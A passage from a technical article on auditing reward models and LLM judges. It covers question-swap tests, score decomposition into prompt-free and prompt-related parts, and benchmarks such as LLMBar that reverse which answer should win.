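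Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested closer variants, including a sub-question of the original and a broader question that contained it, on 170 to 199 single-turn questions each. Penalties for the six larger models fell to between 0.67 and 1.29. This is reasonable, since an answer to a broad question also covers its parts, and an answer to one part partly answers the broad question.

Which of these variants is harder depends on the measure. All six models had a slightly larger average penalty for the sub-question than for the broader question, but much lower win rates, at 0.69 to 0.79 for the sub-question and 0.90 to 0.95 for the broader one. Some answers must lose a lot under the sub-question while a fifth or more lose nothing, which the average penalty alone does not show.

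Using several substitute questions per answer is also worthwhile. In the audit, scores varied about as much with the choice of wrong question as with the choice of answer, so a single substitute gives a noisy result. Using three random substitutes instead of four changed the larger models' win rates by at most about one percentage point.

### Results for LLM judges

There is less evidence on LLM judges. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested three open models as judges on HelpSteer, with 378 questions and four answers to each. They asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each.

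| LLM judge | Penalty, random | Win rate, random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 2.92 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.24 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.06 | 0.96 |

The smaller Llama judge has the larger penalty but the lower win rate. The win rate is the better comparison here because it depends only on the order of the scores. The penalty also depends on $s$, and these judges' ratings bunch near the top of the scale. On HelpSteer2, for instance, the most probable rating was 5 for 55% to 77% of answers. If nearly every answer gets almost the same rating under its own question, $s$ is small and even a modest drop produces a large penalty.

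A wrong question can also make a judge more likely to write something other than a rating. The smaller Llama judge put less than 90% of its probability on the five rating digits for 8% of inputs with the right question and 24% with a wrong one. The weighted average doesn't reflect this change, because it rescales the digits' probabilities to add up to 1.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not give these judges the related tasks. They tested their two closed judges, both Claude models, with a generic instruction but not with wrong questions. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well current judges detect a subtle mismatch.

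An LLM judge's penalty for a wrong question also depends on what the judge is told to rate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, asked five models to rate music clips from 1 to 5, either for musical quality or for how well the clip matched its text prompt. A wrong prompt lowered the four smaller judges' match ratings by up to 0.46 points and their quality ratings by at most 0.11. The largest judge's match ratings fell by 1.57 points and its quality ratings by 1.05. A small penalty may therefore mean that the judge followed instructions that didn't mention the question. The audit should use the instructions that the developer uses in practice.

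### Score shifts shared by all answers to a question

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't put scores under different questions on a common scale, so an evaluator may add some amount $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to question $x$. This changes each difference in the swap test by $c(x)-c(x')$.

In the basil example, suppose the model scores every answer to the seed question 4 points higher. The basil answer now gets 5 for that question instead of 1, so it no longer wins, and its penalty drops from 2.4 to 2.0. The model still ranks the answers to each question in the same order.

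With random substitutes, these shifts largely cancel out in the average drop, because each question is used about equally often as an original and as a substitute. They still add noise to the win rate. Questions on the same subject probably have similar shifts, which may be why Tulu-3 wins more often against related tasks than against random questions. The related-task comparison also has three rivals instead of four, which may contribute.

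The shifts also increase $s$, which makes the penalty look smaller. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with different losses. Averaged over five runs, the penalty was 2.00 with the Bradley-Terry loss and 2.75 with regression on the ratings, although both kinds of model were right on about 75% of held-out pairs. But 54% of the variation in the Bradley-Terry models' scores lay between questions, compared with 33% for the regression models. Dividing by the spread *within* questions instead gives penalties of roughly 2.9 and 3.4, which reduces the gap from 38% to 14%. The same correction raises Tulu-3's penalty to about 1.8 and the other five large models' penalties to between 4.0 and 5.2, so the increase in $s$ doesn't explain why Tulu-3's penalty is so low.

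An auditor can remove the shift by swapping two answers at once. Let $y_1$ be an answer to $x_1$ and $y_2$ an answer to $x_2$, and compute

$$\big[r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_1,y_2)\big]-\big[r(x_2,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big].$$

Each bracket is the reward gap between the two answers under one question, so $c(x_1)$ and $c(x_2)$ both cancel. The result should be positive. The same design works for an LLM judge that only chooses between answers. The judge is given the same two answers under each question, and its choice should switch when the question changes.

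Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a different control, replacing every answer with the same reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." Any difference in that reply's score must therefore come from the question. Against random substitutes, the original question won 19% to 21% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

That result is a useful check on the code but weak evidence about the evaluators. The substitutes come from the same pool as the originals, so for a fixed reply, each of the five questions is equally likely to score highest, and any evaluator would average about 20%.

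The control is more informative for the related tasks, because Qwen3-8B wrote those questions and they could differ systematically from the originals. Five of the seven models stayed at chance (25%). But the original question won 43% of the time for DPA and 47% for Skywork Llama, even though the reply was unrelated to the questions. The questions themselves therefore account for part of these two models' related-task penalties, including Skywork Llama's 2.55, the largest in the audit.

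Subtracting the fixed reply's score would not solve the problem, because that score is a poor estimate of the shift. Across questions, its correlation with the average score of the real answers ranged from −0.30 to 0.40.

### The end-of-sequence marker

Many reward models take their score from the output at the end-of-text token, so the penalty shrinks when that token is missing. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) notes that the outputs at other positions are not valid scores and are almost always negative.

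Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that those other outputs mean little. Seven ordinary reward models picked the better answer 84% to 94% of the time when judged by their output at the last token, but only 48% to 60% of the time when judged by their output halfway through the answer. Models that Nikulkov trained to give meaningful scores throughout reached up to 89% at the same halfway point, so the missing half of the answer isn't the main reason for the drop.

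If the auditor leaves out the end marker, the score comes from whatever token happens to be last, where ordinary training never asked for a score. The table gives Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's random-swap penalties with and without it:

| Reward model | Penalty with end marker | Penalty without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 3.60 | 2.22 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 1.09 | 0.52 |
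| ArmoRM 8B | 3.64 | 0.68 |
| URM 8B | 3.25 | 0.28 |

DPA, the sixth large model, doesn't use such a marker. Removing the marker at the start of the text changed the penalties by at most 0.12.

Without the end marker, URM would appear to ignore the question almost entirely. It is easy to drop the marker by accident, for example by joining question and answer by hand instead of using the model's own template, or by cutting off long inputs on the right. Reproducing the evaluator's published benchmark score before running the swap is a good safeguard. In twelve such checks on seven models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came within 1.0 point of the published figure.

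### Off-topic answers and choices between on-topic ones

A high win rate on random swaps shows that the evaluator detects off-topic answers, but not that it would prefer an on-topic answer to an off-topic one, because the test compares each answer only with itself. Zeng and colleagues compared an on-topic answer with an off-topic one for each question. A weak model answered the question, and a stronger model or a person answered a similar one. With plain instructions, GPT-4 chose the on-topic answer 64.2% of the time, compared with 93.5% on ordinary pairs.

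This result overstates how often such errors happen, because the researchers kept items that had misled ChatGPT-based judges and because GPT-4 is now an old model. But it shows that a judge can prefer a polished answer even when it answers a different question.

The Focus part of RewardBench 2 makes a similar comparison, using rejected answers that respond to slightly altered versions of the question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report Focus scores for their six larger models, and the random-swap penalty predicts these scores poorly. ArmoRM has the largest penalty, 3.65, but scores 73%, while URM scores 97% with a penalty of 3.25.

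The related-task penalty does much better. The three models with penalties above 2 score 94% to 97%, ArmoRM (1.90) scores 73%, DPA (1.77) scores 75%, and Tulu-3 (1.08) scores 51%. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is a good reason to include related tasks in any audit.

Even a perfect result on related tasks would leave open how the evaluator chooses between two answers that both attempt the right task. Consider an evaluator that computes

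$$r(x,y) = g(y) + m \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ attempts the task in } x\,],$$

where $g(y)$ depends only on the answer and $m$ is a large bonus. Every answer loses $m$ under a wrong question, so the win rate is 100% and the penalty is $m/s$, which can be as large as one likes. But when both answers attempt the task, both get the bonus and the reward gap is just $g(y_1)-g(y_2)$. The evaluator then ranks them exactly as it would if it had never seen the question. In best-of-n sampling, the candidates are usually all attempts at the same task, so this evaluator could pass the swap test and still make nearly all its selections from the answers alone.

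The swapped scores give some evidence of how close real models come to this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how strongly the gap between two answers' scores followed the gap between their human ratings. On HelpSteer2, when people rated one answer a standard deviation above the other, Tulu-3 scored it 0.30 standard deviations higher under the right question and 0.23 higher under random wrong questions. For Skywork Llama, the figure fell from 0.46 to 0.06.

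About three quarters of Tulu-3's preference for the better-rated answer remained when the answers were paired with a wrong question, but very little of Skywork Llama's did. The results differed on HelpSteer, where Tulu-3's figure fell from 0.34 to 0.13 and Skywork Llama's fell from 0.34 to −0.22. The negative figure means that Skywork Llama scored better answers lower under a wrong question, perhaps because they were more specific to their own questions. How much of a preference comes from the answers alone therefore depends on the data as well as the model, and the mismatch penalty doesn't measure it.

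## Measuring how much of a preference comes from the answers alone

Best-of-n selection and preference training depend on the gap between two answers' scores, so an auditor also needs to know how much of that gap comes from the question. It helps to write each score as a sum of three parts:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + m(x,y).$$

Here $a(x)$ is a shift that all answers to question $x$ share, $b(y)$ is the credit that answer $y$ gets regardless of the question, and $m(x,y)$ depends on how well the answer fits the question.

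### What the penalty and the gap contain

When a wrong question $x'$ replaces $x$, the answer's score drops by

$$r(x,y)-r(x',y) = \big[a(x)-a(x')\big] + \big[m(x,y)-m(x',y)\big].$$

The gap between two answers to the same question is

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) = \big[b(y_1)-b(y_2)\big] + \big[m(x,y_1)-m(x,y_2)\big].$$

The term $b(y)$ cancels in the drop, so even a large mismatch penalty contains no information about how strongly the evaluator favours some answers whatever the question. In the gap, $a(x)$ cancels and $b(y)$ remains.

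Suppose an imaginary reward model scores a long and a short answer to the basil question:

| Question | Long answer | Short answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I keep cut basil fresh? (their own) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| What caused the stock market crash of 1929? | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Write a Python function that reverses a string. | −2 | −4 | 2 |

Both answers lose 7 or 8 points under a wrong question, so the model detects the mismatch. But it scores the long answer 2 points higher under all three questions.

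Demir and colleagues measured two of these parts by swapping demographic words in the prompts. The shift shared by all answers corresponds to $a(x)$, and the extra score that answers got under the prompt they were written for belongs to $m(x,y)$. The design can't estimate $b(y)$ because that part is the same under both prompts.

The split needs a convention, because adding 2 to $b(y)$ and subtracting 2 from $m(x,y)$ under every question leaves all the scores unchanged. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for statistical models in general and solves it by keeping in the interaction term only what the simpler terms can't express. Here, that makes $m(x,y)$ average to zero over the questions. $b(y)$ then depends on which questions are used, so a statement about how much of a preference comes from the answers alone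 is incomplete unless it specifies them.

### One reward model under random questions

Mao and colleagues tested how the score gap between two answers changes with the question in the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B. They took pairs of answers from two of the model's training datasets and replaced each question with others drawn at random from the same dataset. They then plotted the gap under the original question alongside the mean and standard deviation of the gaps under the substitutes. The average gap stayed close to the original, so an answer that scored 3 points higher than the other as a reply to its own question would still score roughly 3 points higher, on average, as a reply to unrelated ones.

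This suggests that $b(y_1)-b(y_2)$ makes up most of this model's gaps. But this is only one model, and it may have memorised which answers won in pairs from its own training data. The spread of the substitute gaps also matters, since their mean can be close to the original gap even when individual substitute questions change it a lot.

### Splitting a single gap

Mao and colleagues also split the gap for a single pair of answers. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap under question $x$. They divide it into a prompt-free gap $d$, which is the same under every question, and a prompt-related gap $\Delta(x)-d$. They explain that the prompt-free gap shows which answer the model would prefer without the question, and the prompt-related gap shows what the question adds.

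They define $d$ as the constant that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta(x)-d)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where the average runs over plausible questions for the two answers. Once $d$ is subtracted, the model favours neither answer on average.

For example, suppose there are three equally weighted questions, with gaps of 3, 1 and −1. If $d=1$, the remaining gaps are 2, 0 and −2. The sigmoid turns these into 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, which average 0.50, so $d=1$ is the solution. If the gap under the answers' own question is 3, 1 point of it is prompt-free and 2 points are prompt-related.

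The average falls steadily as $d$ rises, so a binary search can find the solution using only the model under test. If all scores lie between −4 and 4, every gap lies between −8 and 8, and the search starts at the midpoint, 0. The average there is 0.65, which is too high, so the solution must be above 0. The next midpoint is 4, where the average is 0.11, which is too low, so the solution must be below 4. At 2 the average is 0.35, still too low, and at 1 it reaches the target of 0.50.

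### Where the one-half rule comes from

Mao and colleagues derive the rule from conditions on information. Imagine drawing a random verdict for every pair in the dataset, with the probabilities that the gaps imply. The full verdict uses the whole gap under the actual question, and the hidden-question verdict uses the model's average preference over plausible questions. The prompt-free and prompt-related gaps each produce a verdict as well. The conditions are:

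- The prompt-related verdict carries no information about the hidden-question verdict.
- The prompt-free verdict carries as much information about the hidden-question verdict as about the full one, so it contains nothing that depends on the question.
- The prompt-related verdict has the highest possible entropy, which means that over the whole dataset it comes out each way half the time.

Without the entropy condition, a split that made every prompt-related gap infinitely positive and every prompt-free gap infinitely negative would qualify. That split would be useless, because each verdict would be the same in every case and so carry no information.

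Mao and colleagues prove that the one-half rule meets all the conditions. Other splits can meet them too, because the conditions apply to verdicts pooled over the whole dataset, so a value of $d$ that is too high for some pairs can offset one that is too low for others. The one-half rule has the advantage of balancing each pair separately.

### Why not take a simple average?

A simpler method would be to average each answer's score over the questions and compare the averages. Mao and colleagues reject this with an invented example. For 0.1% of questions, answer A scores 1,000,000 and answer B scores 0. For the rest, A scores 0 and B scores 1. The averages are 1,000 for A and about 1 for B, although B is better for 99.9% of questions. The one-half rule gives a prompt-free gap of about 1 point in B's favour.

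They also object that scores under different questions have no common scale. This matters less when both answers' scores are averaged over the same questions, because any shift $a(x)$ then cancels. The stronger objection is that a few extreme gaps can dominate an average. If the gap of 3 in the earlier example were 30, the simple average would rise from 1 to 10, but $d$ would rise only to about 1.35.

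The one-half rule behaves like a mean when the gaps are small and like a median when they are large, because the sigmoid is nearly straight around zero and flattens out further away. Multiplying all the scores by 10 can therefore change the share of a gap that counts as prompt-free. In a Bradley-Terry model, the scale is meaningful because a gap of 1 always represents a 73–27 preference. A model trained to predict ratings has no such scale, so an auditor comparing the two kinds of model could also report the median gap.

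### Choosing and weighting the questions

Ideally, the average would cover the questions that could have led to both answers. Such questions are hard to sample directly, so Mao and colleagues use a form of importance sampling. They draw questions from the dataset and weight each one by the probability that it would produce these two answers. If they have access to the model that wrote the answers, they can calculate this probability from its token probabilities. Otherwise, they give a fixed weight $p$ to the question the answers were written for and divide the remaining $1-p$ equally among the other questions.

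The choice of $p$ matters a great deal. This table shows its effect on the example with gaps of 3, 1 and −1, where 3 is the gap under the answers' own question:

| Weight of own question | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |

When $p=1$, the whole gap counts as prompt-free by definition. Mao and colleagues defend this as a pessimistic estimate, because there is no other question to show that the preference depends on the question. This estimate may suit their training method, which uses $d$ to decide which pairs to train on first, but in an audit it would make any evaluator appear to ignore the question.

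Exact probabilities could cause the same problem. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and each is 10% more likely under the original question than under another one. The whole answer is then about 190 million times as likely under the original question ($1.1^{200}$), so the other question gets almost no weight. For an audit, it seems better to leave out the original question, weight the substitutes equally, and compare the resulting $d$ with the original gap.

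### Two toy experiments

Mao and colleagues checked the decomposition on their two altered versions of SHP, a public dataset of human preferences. One is biased towards longer answers, and the other includes reversed copies of half the pairs. They plotted the prompt-free and prompt-related gaps for a sample of pairs at four points during training.

On the length-biased data, the prompt-free gap rose quickly for pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and fell for pairs in which it was shorter. A model learning to favour length would produce this pattern, so the measure detects a preference that the researchers had built into the data.

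On the data with reversed copies, the prompt-free gap strongly favoured the answers that people had originally rejected. This result is harder to interpret because each copied pair's own question includes a request for a long or short response. If that question has a large weight, even a model that correctly follows the request will appear to have a large prompt-free preference for the originally rejected answer.

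The researchers also tested the finished models on RewardBench and compared ordinary training with a method that trains first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased | Ordinary | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Length-biased | Small gaps first | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
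| Originals and reversed copies | Ordinary | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| Originals and reversed copies | Small gaps first | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| Originals only | Ordinary | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |

Using the prompt-free gap to order the training data raised the average by 5.2 points on both altered datasets, while the standard deviation between runs was about 1 point. This suggests that the gap helps identify which pairs encourage a bias. But every model in the table scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing, on Chat Hard and Safety, so the experiments can't show how large the prompt-free part is in a competent reward model.

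### Where the decomposition doesn't fit

The method assumes that a score is the sum of its two parts, which may not be true. To test a case where it isn't, Mao and colleagues built an artificial reward by multiplying an answer's relative length by a number for how well it suited the question. Most of the pairs with a shorter preferred answer still got smaller prompt-free gaps than the others, as they should under a length bias. So the method can help find suspicious pairs even when its values are inaccurate. Mao and colleagues acknowledge the inaccuracy, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score on its own.

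They also exclude two kinds of evaluator. The first is a language model that reads both answers together and names the better one, because its choice can depend on their order. The second is the implicit reward from direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the probabilities that two versions of a policy give to an answer, because those probabilities can be very unstable when the question and answer don't match. An auditor can still test an LLM judge by showing it the same two answers under many questions, in both orders, and counting how often it keeps its original choice.

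### When the answers should decide

A sound evaluator should prefer a fluent answer to a garbled one under almost any question. Mao and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat a large prompt-free gap as a prejudice and say that preferences should ideally depend only on the prompt-related part.

Human preferences also depend partly on the answer alone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) added several simple features to a reward model and found that the two most informative on their own were the answer's toxicity, which can often be judged without the question, and the similarity in meaning between question and answer.

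A prompt-free preference is therefore a problem when it is stronger than people's own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the two for individual features such as length, list formatting and jargon. It measures how closely each feature correlates with human choices and with a reward model's choices, and treats a higher correlation for the model as a sign that it over-relies on that feature. The bias in the training data can be slight. For instance, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time.

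An auditor can similarly compare $d$ with people's preferences by asking them which answer they would prefer without knowing the question. If 70% choose the first answer, the matching Bradley-Terry gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A prompt-free gap of 3 would correspond to about 95% choosing it, far more than the 70% who did.

Another difficulty is that the two answers may have no sensible ranking under a random question. If someone asked for a Python function, neither a long nor a short answer about basil would help, so an evaluator makes no clear mistake whether it still prefers the long answer or switches to the short one. The substitution result for QRM-Llama3-8B shows that the model's preferences hardly depend on the question, but it doesn't show how many of its verdicts are wrong.

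Relevance to the question also does little to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones in ordinary preference data. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from the answer, and used the reconstruction error to measure how well the question and answer matched. They tested this measure on 300 pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. It scored the preferred answer as a better match than a stylistic rewrite of the same answer 87.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones.

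One would expect this if both answers are usually on topic. The measure is rough, though, and could miss whether an answer meets a specific constraint. It can also mislead on safety because, as Lu and colleagues note, a proper refusal may look less relevant than a harmful answer.

A more informative test keeps the same two answers and changes the question, so that both answers still address it but a different one is better. Suppose one answer says to stand the basil in a glass of water, and the other says to freeze the leaves in oil. The glass of water is better for someone who wants fresh leaves this week, and freezing is better for someone who wants to cook with them in winter. If the evaluator prefers the same answer for both people, one of its verdicts is wrong.

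## Small edits to the question that should change the verdict

The pair of basil questions is an example of the most demanding test of whether an evaluator uses the question. The two questions differ in one detail, which decides which of two fixed, on-topic answers is better. An evaluator can pass a related-task swap by detecting that the task has changed, but here it has to find the detail and apply it to the answers.

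| Edit | Two versions of the question | Better answer under each |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Pancakes for 2 people / for 12 people | Recipe with 150 g of flour / with 900 g |
| A negation | A birthday cake with nuts / without nuts | Almond cake / lemon sponge |
| A length or format limit | Explain vaccines in one sentence / in three paragraphs | The short explanation / the long one |
| The audience | Explain stents to a patient / to a trainee cardiologist | The plain explanation / the technical one |
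| A fact in an earlier turn | The user is travelling with a toddler / alone, and later asks for an evening plan | Early dinner by the river / late-night concert |
| A fact in a supplied document | The minutes put the next meeting on Tuesday / on Thursday, and the user wants a reminder | Reminder for Tuesday / for Thursday |

The last two edits are outside the user's final request, so they also test whether the evaluator reads the rest of the input. In every row, one of the answers fits the new detail, whereas the random numbers Xu and colleagues put into mathematics problems left every solution wrong.

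### Scoring the pairs

Suppose $y_1$ should win under question $x$ and $y_2$ under the edited question $x'$. The evaluator gets both versions right if the reward gap $\Delta(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ is positive and $\Delta(x')$ is negative.

An evaluator that ignores the question picks the same answer for both versions of it and is right exactly once. It therefore scores 50% when each verdict is scored separately and 0% when both must be right. Favoring answers for their length, tone or accuracy can't improve either score if the evaluator still ignores the question.

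Let $B$ be the share of pairs with both verdicts right and $W$ the share with both wrong. The remaining pairs have one right verdict each, so the item-by-item accuracy is $A = B + (1-B-W)/2$, which rearranges to

$$B - W = 2A - 1.$$

An accuracy of 75% is therefore compatible with any value of $B$ from 50% to 75%. It helps to report both $B$ and $W$, as these imaginary evaluators show:

| Evaluator | Item by item | Both right | Both wrong |
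|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the question | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each verdict | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Applies the detail in 60% of pairs, otherwise ignores it | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Always applies the detail | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If the auditor shuffles the answer order separately for each version of the question, an LLM judge that always picks the first answer could get both verdicts right a quarter of the time. The auditor can prevent this by running both versions in both orders and requiring all four verdicts to be right.

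With a reward model, the auditor can also measure how far the edit moved the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose the glass-of-water answer outscores the freezing answer by 3 points for the person who wants fresh leaves and by 1 point for the person cooking in winter. The model fails the pair because it prefers the glass of water both times, but it did respond to the edit. The midpoint of the two gaps is 2, which reflects a preference for the glass of water across both questions, and the edit moves the gap only 1 point to either side of that midpoint. A model gets both verdicts right only if this movement is larger than the size of the midpoint. A failure can therefore mean that the model missed the detail or that it gave the detail too little weight.

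### Building the pairs

1. Choose two good answers and write, or have a language model write, two versions of the question that differ in one detail.
2. Show each version to different people, with the answers in random order. Ask which answer is better and whether it is acceptable. Keep the pair only if their preference reverses.
3. Write a placebo edit, which changes about as many words in the same place but has no bearing on the answers, such as where the user bought the basil.
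4. Balance the set, so that no simple rule about the questions predicts the winner.

For *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had a language model make 282 small edits that were meant to leave an answer's correct labels unchanged, and kept 201 (71%) after a human check. They edited answers, not questions, but an auditor who generates questions should also expect to discard some after checking.

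Placebo edits show whether the evaluator responds to the detail or to any change at all. If its verdict switches on 60% of the real edits and 5% of the placebos, the detail affects the verdict. If the rates are 60% and 50%, most of the switching has some other cause.

Imbalance is easy to miss because each answer wins once in every pair. If every edit adds a length limit, for example, the shorter answer always wins under the longer question, and an evaluator could learn that rule without reading the limit. Some edits should therefore ask for more detail, and some should remove a limit. Imbalance can also inflate scores in benchmarks that don't use pairs. In MCJudgeBench, judges decide whether an answer meets each constraint. The correct label is "yes" in 555 of 653 cases, so a judge that always said "yes" would be right 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report a score that gives the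 rarer labels equal weight.

Some edits leave both answers bad. If the user now wants to dry the basil, neither the glass of water nor the freezer helps, and the evaluator's preference between them means little. The acceptability question in step 2 identifies these cases.

Other edits are easy to spot because they are oddly worded. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues put a constraint such as "exactly 23 words" in front of ordinary questions, with a note that meeting it took priority over quality. Few users write like this, so a judge may behave differently on normal questions. An auditor can show people both versions and ask which was edited. If they guess right much more than half the time, the edit needs rewriting.

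Test results can also be skewed when a judge is scored against labels it wrote itself. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, used GPT-4 Turbo to write and filter their test pairs, then included it among the judges. If a model is wrong about what suits a beginner, it can write that mistake into the labels and later be marked correct for repeating it. Writing the labels doesn't always give a model an advantage, though. When GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same answers on behalf of five invented users, it later agreed with its own labels 73.8% of the time as a judge, while Llama 3 70B Instruct agreed with them 79.6% of the time.

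The best protection against wrong labels is to have people check them blind. Pitis and colleagues did this for 100 samples of each kind of pair, and people agreed with 97% of the labels in one set and 95% in the other. Even a 5% error rate in the labels would mean that a perfect evaluator would be scored as getting both verdicts right on only 90% to 95% of pairs.

### LLMBar

LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, is an early test of this kind, although most of it uses only one version of each question. 134 of its 419 items are "Neighbor" items, the comparisons described earlier between an on-topic answer and a more polished off-topic one.

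One Neighbor item asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The closest sufficiently different question in the dataset asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. A weak model answered the first question with 144, which the researchers corrected to 96. The competing answer explains the general formula in full sentences. The correct choice is "96" because the user asked for a number.

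To find difficult items, the researchers ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate, with the two answers in both orders, and discarded it if most of the eight verdicts were right. Two authors who hadn't curated the data agreed on 57 of 60 items sampled from the adversarial part of LLMBar, which includes Neighbor.

The table gives accuracy on the Neighbor items. Under the fuller instructions, the judge had to prioritize whether an answer followed the user's instruction, and to write its own checklist and reference answer before deciding.

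| Judge (2023) | Plain instructions | Fuller instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 51.1% | 69.8% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 19.0% | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT | 17.9% | 38.1% |

Two reward models scored 17.9% and 38.1%. Scores this far below 50% mean that these evaluators usually preferred the polished answer, although the filter counts especially against ChatGPT. The design also lets an evaluator that favors plain answers score well without reading the question, because the more polished answer is usually wrong. An auditor can prevent this by also testing the same answers with the related question, for which the polished answer should win.

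Results for recent judges vary widely. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) found that the majority vote of five LLM judges was wrong on 37% of LLMBar items, compared with about 23% for GPT-4 with plain instructions in 2023. *VERA* (2026) reports that its training method raised accuracy on the adversarial items from 60% to 65% for a judge with 8 billion parameters, and from 57% to 70% for one with 14 billion. Stronger judges do much better, and *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMBar as close to saturation. A low score is therefore still a warning, but the benchmark no longer distinguishes well among the best judges.

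The judge's instructions can also be tailored to the test. For Neighbor items, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tells the judge to check that an answer "solves the stated task, not a similar neighbor". The resulting score measures what the judge can do after a warning that it won't get in ordinary use.

### Two true reversals in LLMBar

A less well-known part of the LLMBar study uses both the original and edited versions of each question. Zeng and colleagues took questions with a helpful answer and had GPT-4 write an unhelpful answer to each. The helpful answer should win under the original question. They then added a prefix asking for an unhelpful answer, so the unhelpful answer should win instead.

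The table shows the results when the judge instructions included the rule about following the user's instruction. The last column follows from the two accuracies. The share of pairs with both verdicts right can't be higher than the lower accuracy, or lower than the sum of the two accuracies minus 100%.

| Judge | Original question | Unhelpful answer requested | Item by item | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
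| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 98.3% | 80.5% | 89.4% | 78.8–80.5% |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 99.2% | 20.3% | 59.8% | 19.5–20.3% |
| Falcon 180B | 97.5% | 9.3% | 53.4% | 6.8–9.3% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 99.2% | 5.9% | 52.6% | 5.1–5.9% |

On the original questions alone, all five judges look nearly perfect. On both versions together, LLaMA 2 and Falcon come close to the 50% and 0% that an evaluator would score if it ignored the question. The request is strange, and the researchers again filtered the items against ChatGPT, but neither explains why GPT-4 did so well while LLaMA 2 failed.

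The March 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 84.7% on the reversed questions and the June version scored 20.3%, so an audit of one version may not hold for the next. When the March version was asked to explain its reasoning before answering, its score fell to 29.7%. The researchers found that its explanations often ignored the request for an unhelpful answer and supported the helpful one.

The other reversal used addition problems, with one solution worked in base 9 and another in base 10. With the same rule in its instructions, GPT-4 was right 21.3% of the time when the question specified base 9 and 63.9% when it specified base 10. These two scores average below 50%, so GPT-4 got both verdicts wrong more often than it got both right. ChatGPT scored exactly 50% on both versions, but its choice changed every time the answers swapped places, so it was choosing by position alone.

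These failures don't prove that the judges overlooked the base, because checking the sums is also difficult. With the fuller instructions, GPT-4 scored 93.5% and 94.4%, so it could judge most of these solutions correctly when it first worked out what a good answer should contain.

### Reversing the context

Pitis and colleagues built a much larger set of reversals. They started with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two reasonable criteria and two good answers, so that each criterion favoured a different answer. The instructions ruled out directly opposite criteria, such as "concise" and "detailed". GPT-4 Turbo also turned each criterion into a scenario explaining why the user was asking. After filtering, 1,000 pairs remained for testing and about 10,000 for training.

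In one pair, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, either for a nutrition class project or for a business competition. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The last column is from Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset with a similar structure. Its context is a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to a model.

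| Evaluator | No context | Criterion | Scenario | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B (reward model) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Mistral RM 7B (reward model) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.4 | 85.0 | 74.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

All five evaluators use the context, but their accuracy drops by 10 to 15 points when they have to infer the criterion from a scenario. Unclear scenarios are unlikely to be the main reason, since people agreed with 95% of the labels. Pitis and colleagues don't report how often both verdicts in a pair were right, but GPT-4 Turbo's 74.8% accuracy on scenarios implies that it got both right in about 50% to 75% of pairs.

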